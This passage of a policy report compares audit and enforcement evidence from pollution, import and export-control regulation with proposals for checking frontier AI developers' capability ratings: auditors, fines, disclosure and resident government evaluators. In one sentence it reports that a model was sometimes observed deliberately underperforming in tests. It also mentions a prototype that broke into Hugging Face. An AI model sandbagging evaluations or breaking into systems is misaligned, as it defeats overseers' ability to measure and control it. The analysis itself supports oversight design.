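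The researchers cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks because they introduced them as a package. The accuracy bonus started a year later, and reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped at that point. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the evidence is observational, and something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues doubt that a higher fee alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have kept the money.

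The new system did not lead more plants to submit an audit. Around 30 percent submitted none in a given year under both systems, and the researchers found signs that, under the old system, these included especially dirty plants. Better auditors can correct false reports but do nothing about missing ones, so a similar reform of export audits would not reach firms that have never classified anything.

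### Norway: asking firms or visiting them

In 2007 Norway's environmental agency began checking about 2,000 firms that imported goods such as electronics and toys from Asia. The law restricted hazardous substances in these goods, so each importer had to work out whether the rules covered its products and whether the products complied. Exporters make a similar judgment when they check their products against a control list.

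Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, describes how the agency turned the checks into an experiment by choosing firms at random for either a self-audit or an on-site audit. In a self-audit, the firm filled in a form about its products and its knowledge of the rules and posted it back. In an on-site audit, an official visited the firm and filled in the same form. The agency carried out 420 self-audits and 114 on-site audits over three years.

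The agency's visits found violations at 54 percent of firms, while self-audits found them at 30 percent. Because the agency chose the firms at random, violations should have been about equally common in both groups. The self-audits therefore missed at least four in nine of the firms that were breaking the rules. Telle treats this as evidence of evasion but accepts that some firms may not have known the rules. For example, an importer that has never heard of a restricted substance will fill in the form incorrectly without intending to deceive.

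Audits also improved later behaviour. Officials found violations at 41 percent of firms that had not been audited the year before and 26 percent of those that had. The reduction was 28 percentage points after a visit and 12 after a self-audit. Japan's trade ministry would need a similar comparison to show that its inspections work. However, about four-fifths of all the audits were self-audits, so some firms may have learned which answers to give rather than how to comply.

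Before the audits began, the agency sent a random group of firms a letter that announced more frequent audits, listed the main rules and warned that it could report serious violations to the police. The agency later found violations at 41 percent of the firms that received the letter and 33 percent of those that did not. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the letter helped. Telle suspects that it failed because the agency was lenient. The agency normally began with a warning and punished only firms that ignored the warning, so a firm lost little by waiting to be caught.

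### What this means for notified bodies

Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for third-party audits has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's, and they know of no such market where someone other than the audited firm hires the auditor. Firms also hire the notified bodies that assess them. Whether notified bodies are as lenient as Gujarat's auditors is unknown, because nobody seems to have had a second body re-examine a random sample of their files.

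There are reasons to expect notified bodies to do better than pollution auditors. When a market has only a few large auditors, each has more reason to protect its reputation, although Duflo and colleagues think recent American experience shows that this is not enough without oversight. Notified bodies also charge far more than the $480 a pollution audit costs, so they can afford to do the work. But they mostly judge documents, which makes cheating harder to detect, because two assessors who disagree about a medical app may both be honest. In pollution audits, somebody is probably cheating if two readings differ widely and always in the plant's favour.

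The Gujarat experiment compared two kinds of outside auditor, and the Norwegian experiment compared officials with self-reports. Neither compared a paid outside assessor with no assessor, so the EU's decision to send more medical apps to notified bodies rests on a plausible argument rather than on their results. The argument is that a firm will probably prepare its file more carefully if it expects someone to read it, even a lenient reader.

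National authorities could copy much of the Gujarat system. They could assign each manufacturer a notified body at random from those with the right expertise, pay it from a common fund, and ask a second body to re-examine one file in five. Because an assessor needs time to learn a complicated product, each assignment could last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditors. For products with measurable performance, a laboratory could do the second check, as German laboratories did with COVID-19 tests.

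### When a fine makes cheating unprofitable

Suppose a sale is worth V, the firm's profit margin is m and the fine is 2V, the most that BIS can impose on all but small sales. If p is the chance that officials discover the violation, then

expected gain from cheating = mV − p × 2V

If the fine is twice the value of the sale, cheating breaks even when the chance of detection, p, is half the profit margin, m. At a 20 percent margin, cheating loses money only if the chance of detection exceeds 10 percent. More generally, if the fine is f times the value of the sale, the break-even chance is m/f.

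This assumes that BIS would have refused a licence and an honest firm would have lost the whole sale. If BIS would have granted one after some delay, the firm gains much less by cheating, and a smaller risk of detection is enough to deter it. The break-even point is also much lower for small sales, because their maximum penalty is fixed at about $374,000. On a $10,000 sale with a $2,000 profit, a detection chance of about 0.5 percent would be enough to deter cheating.

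Repeated sales raise the risk if officials go back through a firm's records. If each of ten shipments has a 2 percent chance of discovery, and one discovery exposes them all, the chance of being caught is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

Actual fines are often well below twice the value of the sale. The law firm Troutman describes three settlements with companies, including GlobalFoundries, that had disclosed their own violations. Exyte, a German firm that settled over equipment supplied to a Chinese chip factory, paid $1.5 million on sales of $2.8 million. Integra Technologies paid $3.3 million on $6.67 million of shipments to Russian users.

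| Case | Fine as a multiple of the sales | Break-even chance of detection at a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 2.0 | 10% |
| Exyte | 0.54 | 37% |
| Integra | 0.49 | 40% |
| GlobalFoundries | 0.03 | None, because the profit exceeds the fine |

The 20 percent margin is an assumption, and the table leaves out legal fees, lost customers and the risk of an export ban. It still shows that a large fine can be too small to deter violations. Nobody knows whether actual detection rates are above these break-even points, because nobody knows how many violations go undetected.

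Fines do little to prevent omissions, because a firm can weigh a fine only if it knows it is taking a risk. A valve seller who has never heard of the control list will behave the same way whether the fine is $1,000 or $1 million. Exyte's Shanghai subsidiary made a similar mistake about licences. It allegedly knew that the equipment was going to a factory on the Entity List, but it failed "to appreciate" that deliveries within China needed a US licence. Its penalty may warn other firms that hear about it.

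A fine can, however, give a firm that knows about the rules a reason to check its classifications more carefully. Suppose a firm has a 5 percent chance of misclassifying a product it sells for $1 million, officials would notice one error in ten, and the fine would be $2 million. The expected fine is

0.05 × 0.10 × $2 million = $10,000

so the firm should be willing to pay up to $10,000 for a review that removes the error. If officials would only send a warning letter, the review saves it nothing in fines.

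The Bureau of Industry and Security often responds to a good-faith misreading or simple carelessness with a warning letter or no action, according to its penalty guidelines, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*. The guidelines also call for care when one inadvertent error, "such as misclassification", has caused many violations. This leniency is fair to firms that tried, but it could create the problem Telle describes, in which a firm does better by not learning the rules. The agency could address this by treating a wrong answer leniently if the firm can produce a dated, reasoned classification, and fining firms that have no record. That would give firms a reason to classify if they know they must, but it would not influence firms that are unaware of the requirement.

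### Discounts for disclosure

A firm that discovers its own violation faces a different calculation. If it would pay D after disclosing and F if officials found the violation themselves, disclosing is cheaper when

p > D/F

For Exyte, D was $1.5 million. Twice the value of its sales was about $5.6 million, and Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) puts the legal maximum at over $5 million. If Exyte had expected to pay the maximum, disclosure would have been cheaper only if the chance of detection was above about 27 percent.

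Most firms that disclose do much better than Exyte. In a report on BIS's 2016 guidelines, the law firm Winston & Strawn noted that fewer than 3 percent of disclosures had led to a civil penalty. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024), a trade adviser says the vast majority still end in warning letters. Legal fees aside, disclosing makes sense when D is close to zero, even if detection is unlikely.

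The discount risks making violations cheap. Steptoe's *New BIS Enforcement Guidance Yields Useful Insight but Few Practical Changes* explains that before BIS abolished its $125,000 cap in 2024, the starting penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious violation was half the value of the transaction, up to the cap. A firm with a 20 percent margin could therefore disclose any sale worth more than $625,000, pay the full starting penalty and still make a profit. Deliberate violators could not count on this, because BIS can treat wilful violations as egregious. But the cap gave careless firms little reason to spend money on classification.

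The GlobalFoundries settlement came after the change, so removing a cap does not guarantee large fines. A firmer rule would discount only the part of a fine that exceeds the profit from the violation. Firms would still save money by disclosing, but they could not keep that profit.

The best before-and-after figures are for disclosures. According to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations*, BIS received 80 percent more disclosures of serious violations in fiscal 2023 than in the year before, and a third more tips from industry about other parties. In April 2023, BIS had announced that deliberately not disclosing a violation would count against a firm. The policy may have contributed to the increases, but it was announced halfway through the fiscal year, and new restrictions on Russia and China had also given firms many more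 rules to break. Disclosures also report errors that have already happened, so an increase doesn't show that firms are making fewer.

Harsher treatment of firms that disclose violations could reverse the trend. Troutman warns that if BIS penalises more of these firms, others may prefer to deal with violations internally. The trade adviser quoted by Export Compliance Daily says he doesn't know many large organisations that take that risk, but small firms may well be different.

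### Guidance

Worked examples help firms that know they have to classify their products and want to do so correctly. One of the Japanese exporters checked its product against only one of the two relevant headings, and a published example of a similar product might have prevented that. Examples cost little to publish, and anyone can use them immediately. But they go out of date when the rules change, and a firm that wants a lower category can pick an example that supports it.

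A ruling on request covers the firm's actual product and protects an honest firm better than a worked example does. But the firm has to realise it needs a ruling, describe the product fully and wait, possibly for weeks. An agency could also publish each ruling without the firm's name, so that other firms can use it as a worked example.

Tiered review, as in the US encryption rules, can catch errors in the most sensitive products, but only if firms put those products in the right tier.

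There is hardly any before-and-after evidence that guidance reduces errors. Nobody seems to have counted misclassified products before and after BIS's encryption reforms or the EU's stricter rule for medical apps. The slight fall in failures among later German COVID-19 tests followed public testing and the loss of funding, not better guidance.

The Norwegian letter comes closest to an experiment on guidance, since it told firms about the rules as well as the audits. It had no measurable benefit, although the margin of error is too wide to rule out a modest one. Some firms may not have read it. The self-audit form seems to have worked better, with violations 12 points lower a year later. This may be because firms had to answer specific questions and return the form, but the agency also followed up on bad answers, which could explain part of the improvement.

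Export agencies could run the same test on classification. They could send a short form about best-selling products to half of a random group of exporters. A year later, officials could classify the products of both halves without knowing which firms had received the form. This would measure errors directly, whereas the Norwegian follow-up relied mostly on firms' own reports.

### Comparing the designs

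The experimental evidence supports inspections and independent auditors. The measures that export and device regulators use most have weaker support.

| Design | Where | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials visit randomly chosen firms | Norwegian importers | Far more violations found than in self-audits, and fewer the next year | Experimental |
| Assigned, centrally paid and back-checked auditors | Gujarat factories | False reports of compliance fell by about 80% | Experimental, for the package |
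| Laboratory tests of products on sale | German COVID-19 tests | Exposed 26 failures among 122 products; no clear improvement later | Observational |
| Registered compliance programmes | Japanese exporters | Firms with one find more of their own violations | Observational |
| Discounts for disclosure | US exporters | Serious disclosures rose by 80% in a year | Observational |
| Assessors whom the firm chooses and pays | EU medical devices | No comparison with self-declaration | Plausible |
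| Lawsuits by competitors | German medical apps | One app moved to outside assessment after a lawsuit | Plausible |
| Rulings on request and tiered review | US exporters | No measured effect on errors | Plausible |

A regulator that can fund only one new measure has better evidence for random inspections than for more guidance. But a "plausible" design may still be a good one. Rulings, for example, could prevent many errors even though no one has counted how many.

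Most of these measures reduce only some kinds of error. Preventing omissions requires measures that reach firms that are not looking for help. Customs forms can do this, and app stores could ask developers for an export classification before they publish an app. Telle suggests a related measure, in which regulators collect the same information from other firms in the sales chain and compare the answers. Random inspections also help if officials select firms from trade or company records rather than from a list of firms that already file reports.

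Fines for under-classification can also encourage over-classification. A firm that can be fined only for choosing too low a category will choose the higher one when in doubt if the extra burden is small. Back-checks don't have this bias if the checker records errors in both directions.

| Type of error | Remedy that addresses it | Why it should work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Worked examples, quick rulings and a second reader for difficult products | The firm wants the right answer and will use help | Plausible |
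| Omitted classification | Random inspections that include firms with no filings; questions on customs forms and in app stores | They reach firms that do not know they should ask | Experimental for inspections in general, plausible for the questions |
| Strategic under-classification | Back-checks by assessors the firm did not choose, and fines that exceed the profit divided by the chance of detection | The firm can no longer buy a favourable answer or expect to gain from a false one | Experimental for the auditors, plausible for the fines |
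| Over-classification | Back-checks that record errors in both directions, and a quick way to lower a category | Holding back a harmless product no longer looks like the safe choice | Plausible |

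## Do the lessons hold for frontier AI capability ratings

Nobody seems to have tested random inspections, assigned auditors or larger fines on developers that rate their own AI models. Whether they would work depends on how closely rating a model resembles classifying a laser or a medical app. In most respects, conditions are less favorable in AI than in the older fields, though a regulator would have far fewer firms to watch.

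### Who writes the category

Photonics misclassified its lasers under a list that BIS had written and that the company could not reword to suit a shipment, whereas AI developers often write the thresholds they apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A developer that matched the highest score on each criterion would score 51 percent overall.

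| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks, including thresholds | 17% | 28% |

The last row matters most for capability ratings. A company with weak governance can copy a competitor, but even the best threshold practices of all twelve companies combined are weak. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Several companies also judge risk relative to their competitors, so standards could slip across the industry without any company appearing to fall behind.

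These scores measure documents and don't directly measure how many ratings are wrong. SaferAI did the scoring, using criteria from a framework largely developed there. A company may also be more careful in practice than on paper, and some of the frameworks have changed since. Still, if a threshold has no measurable condition, an outsider will find it hard to show that a rating is wrong.

AI is worse placed here, and the obvious remedy is for a government to write the categories. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would give federal agencies six months to publish AI hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined other groups in asking the Senate to let the government set binding standards. Official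 categories can be unclear too, as the export control list shows, but a developer could not reword them 12 days before a release.

### Can an outsider repeat the measurement?

A laboratory that measures a laser's pulse length today should get almost the same answer next year. An AI model's measured ability depends much more on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model can break into a test network in 2 percent of attempts. The chance that a tester sees at least one success in n attempts is

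1 − 0.98ⁿ

A model with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt has a 28 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 independent attempts and an 87 percent chance in 100. Three honest testers who allowed different numbers of attempts could therefore report quite different results for the same model, even if they gave it the same tools. A model may also deliberately do badly in tests, as Apollo Research sometimes observed with GPT-5.3-Codex.

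Back-checks could therefore expose ratings that are too low, but they would seldom show that a rating is too high, because a failed attempt to demonstrate a capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

AI has one advantage over COVID-19 tests. Copies of a model are identical, so there are no bad batches, and several teams can test the same model at once. But getting the right copy is difficult, because the public version usually has safeguards that hide some of what the model can do. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* points out that the strongest independent evaluators are a few small organisations that depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

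Some evaluation methods are also lacking. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in a proposed federal framework relied on methods that did not yet exist. This objection is too strong for simple automated tests, which outsiders can already repeat, but it is fair for judgements such as whether a model can replace a world-leading biologist.

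### Ratings that go out of date

An AI model can become more capable after release as users find better prompts and tools, whereas a laser keeps roughly the same specifications after it leaves the factory. The AI developer therefore has to keep track of what users learn to do with the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for deep outside checks on AI companies, warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes stating the assumptions behind each finding and letting the finding lapse when one no longer holds. For instance, an auditor might accept a low hacking rating only while the model works for less than an hour at a time. If the company then lets the model run overnight, someone has to rate it again.

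Such conditions seem better than a fixed timetable. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, would require outside assessment reports on the largest developers at least every six months. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, so a six-monthly report could describe a model the company had already replaced, although the bill lets assessors report more often.

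### A dozen firms instead of thousands

AI's biggest advantage over export control is that a regulator could plausibly examine every important AI rating, whereas an export agency can only sample. The study of frontier frameworks covered the twelve companies that had published a framework. By contrast, about 1,200 Japanese exporters have registered compliance programmes, and most known violations come from firms outside that group.

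Small numbers cause two problems, however. It would take years to learn how often ratings are wrong. If a regulator rechecked ten ratings and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent, because a rate that high would produce ten clean results about one time in twenty:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The other problem is that AI auditors may depend more on each client. A Gujarat auditor who annoyed one textile factory could look for work at hundreds of others, while an AI auditor with six possible clients would lose a sixth of the market. The conflict of interest that made Gujarat's auditors unreliable could therefore be worse in AI, unless someone other than the developer chooses the auditor.

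### What a fine has to outweigh

A fine deters a developer from releasing a model too early only if the chance of detection times the fine exceeds the profit from the early release. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation and counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

Take a company with exactly that revenue, and suppose a new model would raise it by a tenth. Ignoring running costs, each day of earlier release is worth

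0.10 × $500 million ÷ 365 ≈ $137,000

A week's head start is worth $960,000, so one maximum fine would deter the company only if it expected to be caught at least 96 percent of the time. From the eighth day, the gain exceeds the fine, and releasing early would be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the gain would exceed the fine after about nine hours, or just under two days if only a fifth of the extra revenue were profit.

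The July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. On the same assumptions, that would deter the smaller company if the chance of detection were above 14 percent. The larger company would gain $2.7 million a day and could still profit after paying the penalty.

Penalties are much weaker for AI than for exports, where BIS can fine a firm twice the value of the sale. A wrong AI rating also might not lead to a fine at all. SB 53 penalises breaches of a developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a breach is legally unclear. The FRONTIER Act would excuse an inaccurate statement in a model's transparency report if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. This would protect honest errors, but also a self-serving reading that a company's specialists sincerely believed.

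Developers probably fear SB 53's fines less than lawsuits, angry customers and orders like the one that shut down Anthropic's models in June.

### Can anyone undo the harm?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it within hours, whereas Photonics could hardly have recalled its lasers from Shenzhen. The developer loses this advantage if it publishes the weights or someone steals them.

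Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Stelling and colleagues argue that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would remove the chance to learn from accidents as other industries did. Japan's trade ministry can study 218 violations and improve its guidance, but it would be too dangerous for an AI regulator to wait for incidents involving biological weapons to gather similar evidence.

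Export control relies heavily on penalties after the event, which are a poor fit for the worst AI risks. A company may be unable to pay for the damage, and one that expects to go bankrupt anyway has little reason to care about a larger fine. Irreversible harm is an argument for checks before release. It also supports precautionary ratings, because an unnecessary safeguard can be removed later.

### Expert firms under close watch

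There is a good case that most of the export evidence does not apply to AI. The most common failure in Japan's figures is that nobody checked whether a product was controlled, whereas frontier developers very likely know that their models might be dangerous. Unlike a seller of valves, they employ specialists, write long reports on their tests, and face journalists, rivals and watchdog groups who read those reports. Developers have also repeatedly given their models precautionary ratings, which suggests that they don't always choose the least burdensome category.

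On this view, a regulator should mainly make developers publish more. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes a similar logic behind SB 53. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and gives public bodies a role in verifying their claims.

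The objection is valid for some of the lessons. Customs forms, app store questions and introductory guidance help firms that don't know the rules exist, so they would do little for OpenAI or Anthropic.

But expertise is a weaker protection against self-serving classification. At Applied Materials, an experienced exporter, the trade compliance group itself supplied the theory that led to the penalty. The knowledge that helps specialists spot errors a small exporter would miss also lets them construct arguments it would never think of. The companies best able to judge a frontier model are the ones that would profit most from a low rating. The four settlements show that experience and expertise are not enough to prevent self-serving classification, but they can't show how common it is, because BIS chose them for enforcement.

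Developers may also still leave some models unrated. OpenAI, for example, may never have rated the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders can't notice a missing rating if they don't know the model exists.

Companies can also try to influence the law. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and closer to the company's business interests. That is one commentator's reading, and a company may honestly think a lighter law is better. Even so, if the categories moved from company policy into law, the companies that apply them could still influence how they are written.

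The lessons about favourable readings and hired auditors therefore apply better to frontier AI ratings than those about ignorance. They are also the ones the Gujarat experiment supports, so they are a reasonable test for the proposals now before American policymakers.

### Auditors that the company hires

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of frontier AI companies. An audit at the lowest level, which they regard as the best current practice, examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the next level, auditors see more confidential material, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and examine the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

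The audit starts to address the failures in the AI cases at the second level. An auditor who saw only OpenAI's released products would not have found the July prototype, but one who could see internal models and interview staff might have asked who had rated it. Brundage and colleagues want this level soon for the most advanced developers. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the company's, which matters when the company wrote the threshold.

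To make auditors more independent, the paper recommends disclosing financial ties, standardising contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. These proposals go less far than Gujarat's reform, in which the researchers assigned the auditors and a central fund paid them. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models and could gain business from its recommendations, but that hardly explains why they would want to make auditors less dependent on their clients.

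The White House has moved faster and asked for less. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each has since agreed that by 31 December it will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

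Each company hires and presumably pays its own auditor, the same arrangement under which Gujarat's auditors invented pollution readings. The companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts promptly may have little to audit against. Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the accord has no penalties for missing the dates. None of the listed commitments specifically requires an auditor to check a capability rating.

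The evidence gives no reason to expect much from an auditor whom the company picked and whose work nobody rechecks. The accord is still worth taking seriously, because an auditor working on site may notice things no outsider could, and the companies or the government can change the terms later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported in September that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

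The July version of the FRONTIER Act would go further, with two kinds of outside check:

- Large developers would hire a third party each year to audit whether they had followed their own frameworks. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.
- The very largest would also hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. It would send each report to the company and the government at the same time.

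Sending the report to the company and officials at the same time is useful because the company could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The rule on fees is less useful than it looks, because an auditor who is paid the same whatever it finds can still worry about losing next year's contract.

Verifiers could lose their licences, for example if they approved models that turned out to lack acceptable safeguards and had not warned of the problem. Gujarat's auditors faced a similar threat, but it did not stop them from filing false reports. The threat works only if someone is likely to discover a bad assessment. A catastrophe would reveal it too late, so it would be better to have a second team repeat a random share of the assessments.

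The bill would also leave the developer to identify its own risk thresholds, within minimum requirements set by Commerce. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Commerce could raise that limit by regulation, but the text does not authorize the department to lower it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that.

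### Officials inside the company

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would rely on the government instead. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and the models would have to meet government standards. The rival MONITOR Act would require approval before release but, like the revised FRONTIER Act, would leave the checking to independent verification organisations.

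Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) defends the SAFE AI Act by arguing that "the companies write their own rules". The draft addresses that complaint more directly than auditing a company's compliance with its own framework could. It also covers models used only inside the company, where OpenAI's July failure occurred.

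Norway's experiment supports the general idea, since officials' visits found far more violations than self-audits did. But Norwegian officials were checking for known substances in toys and electronics. An AI evaluator may have to decide whether a model could help design a new pathogen, and BIS's disputed classifications and vacant posts suggest that officials may not always have the necessary skills.

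The Washington Examiner piece argues for licensed private verifiers partly because the tests still have to be invented, and private firms could attract investment and talent. That is a good reason to pay outsiders to develop tests, but a weaker one for letting the developer choose who applies them, since government evaluators could use privately developed tests.

Timing is a serious weakness of the draft. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could halt a model by emergency order almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Until then, officials could stop a dangerous model but would lack the resident evaluators who would help them recognise one. The June order on Anthropic's models showed how contentious such a decision can be.

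### Reporting one's own mistake

BIS gives exporters a reason to disclose violations, but the American AI proposals focus on incidents. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or loss of control, and would give developers 72 hours to report one. A developer that discovered in March that it had rated a model too low in January might have no incident to report, because the error might not have led to one yet.

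A rule for rating errors could borrow from export control. The developer would report the error promptly, apply the missing safeguards and receive a lower penalty than if officials had found the error first. For this to work, the ordinary penalty has to be large enough for a discount to matter. Let K be what the correct rating would cost in safeguards and lost sales, F the fine if officials discover the error, and D the reduced fine after disclosure. A company that stays silent pays F and K only if caught, so disclosing is cheaper when the chance of detection exceeds

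(D + K) ÷ (F + K)

Suppose K is $20 million and D is zero. With a $1 million fine, disclosure pays only if the chance of detection is above 95 percent. With a $200 million fine, it pays if the chance is above about 9 percent. California's fine is so small that even waiving it entirely would give a company little reason to disclose.

Employees could report errors that their company would rather not disclose, and they often know whether the testers ran out of time or a manager overruled them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the provisions of an earlier bill, and ARI's letter mentions them as worth considering beyond its minimum demands. No pending bill seems to specifically protect employees who disclose a wrong capability rating. The protection would have to cover honest disagreement, because an employee who sincerely thinks a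 model has crossed a vague threshold may be mistaken.

### What the better designs would cost

Each of the stronger lessons from the older fields favours a particular design for AI, and none is free.

| Lesson | Design for AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Firms read loose categories in their own favour | Government-written thresholds | Officials must keep them up to date, and may draw the line in the wrong place |
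| Auditors please whoever hires them | A regulator assigns auditors, a common fund pays them, and a second team repeats one assessment in five | More outsiders handle secret and dangerous material |
| Visits find more than questionnaires | Government evaluators inside the company | Scarce staff, and possible delays to releases |
| Common tests expose inflated claims | The same automated tests on every developer's models, with safeguards off | Tests go stale, and developers may train models to pass them |
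| Small fines do not deter | Fines that rise with revenue from the model | Companies may over-classify, and honest misjudgements become expensive |
| Firms disclose when silence is risky | Lower penalties for prompt reports, and protection for employees | Some careless companies escape lightly |

Salaries would be a small part of the bill. If the government placed 15 evaluators at each of six companies and each cost $400,000 a year, the total would be

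6 × 15 × $400,000 = $36 million

The $10 billion company in the earlier example would lose about $38 million in revenue if a check delayed one release by two weeks, so delay at a single company could cost more than the evaluators at all six. This is a reason to use evaluators who are already inside the company and can test a model while the developer is still training it. It is also a reason to draw on a pool of auditors who know the companies' systems rather than hire new ones for each model, though auditors who stay too long may grow as lenient as the ones they replaced.

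Back-checks of AI ratings would create a security risk that back-checks of pollution readings don't. To recheck a biology rating properly, the second team has to try to get dangerous information out of a version of the model without safeguards. Each additional team could leak the results or lose control of its access to the model. The regulator could reduce this risk by having the second team work on the developer's premises and by repeating the most hazardous tests less often than the routine ones.
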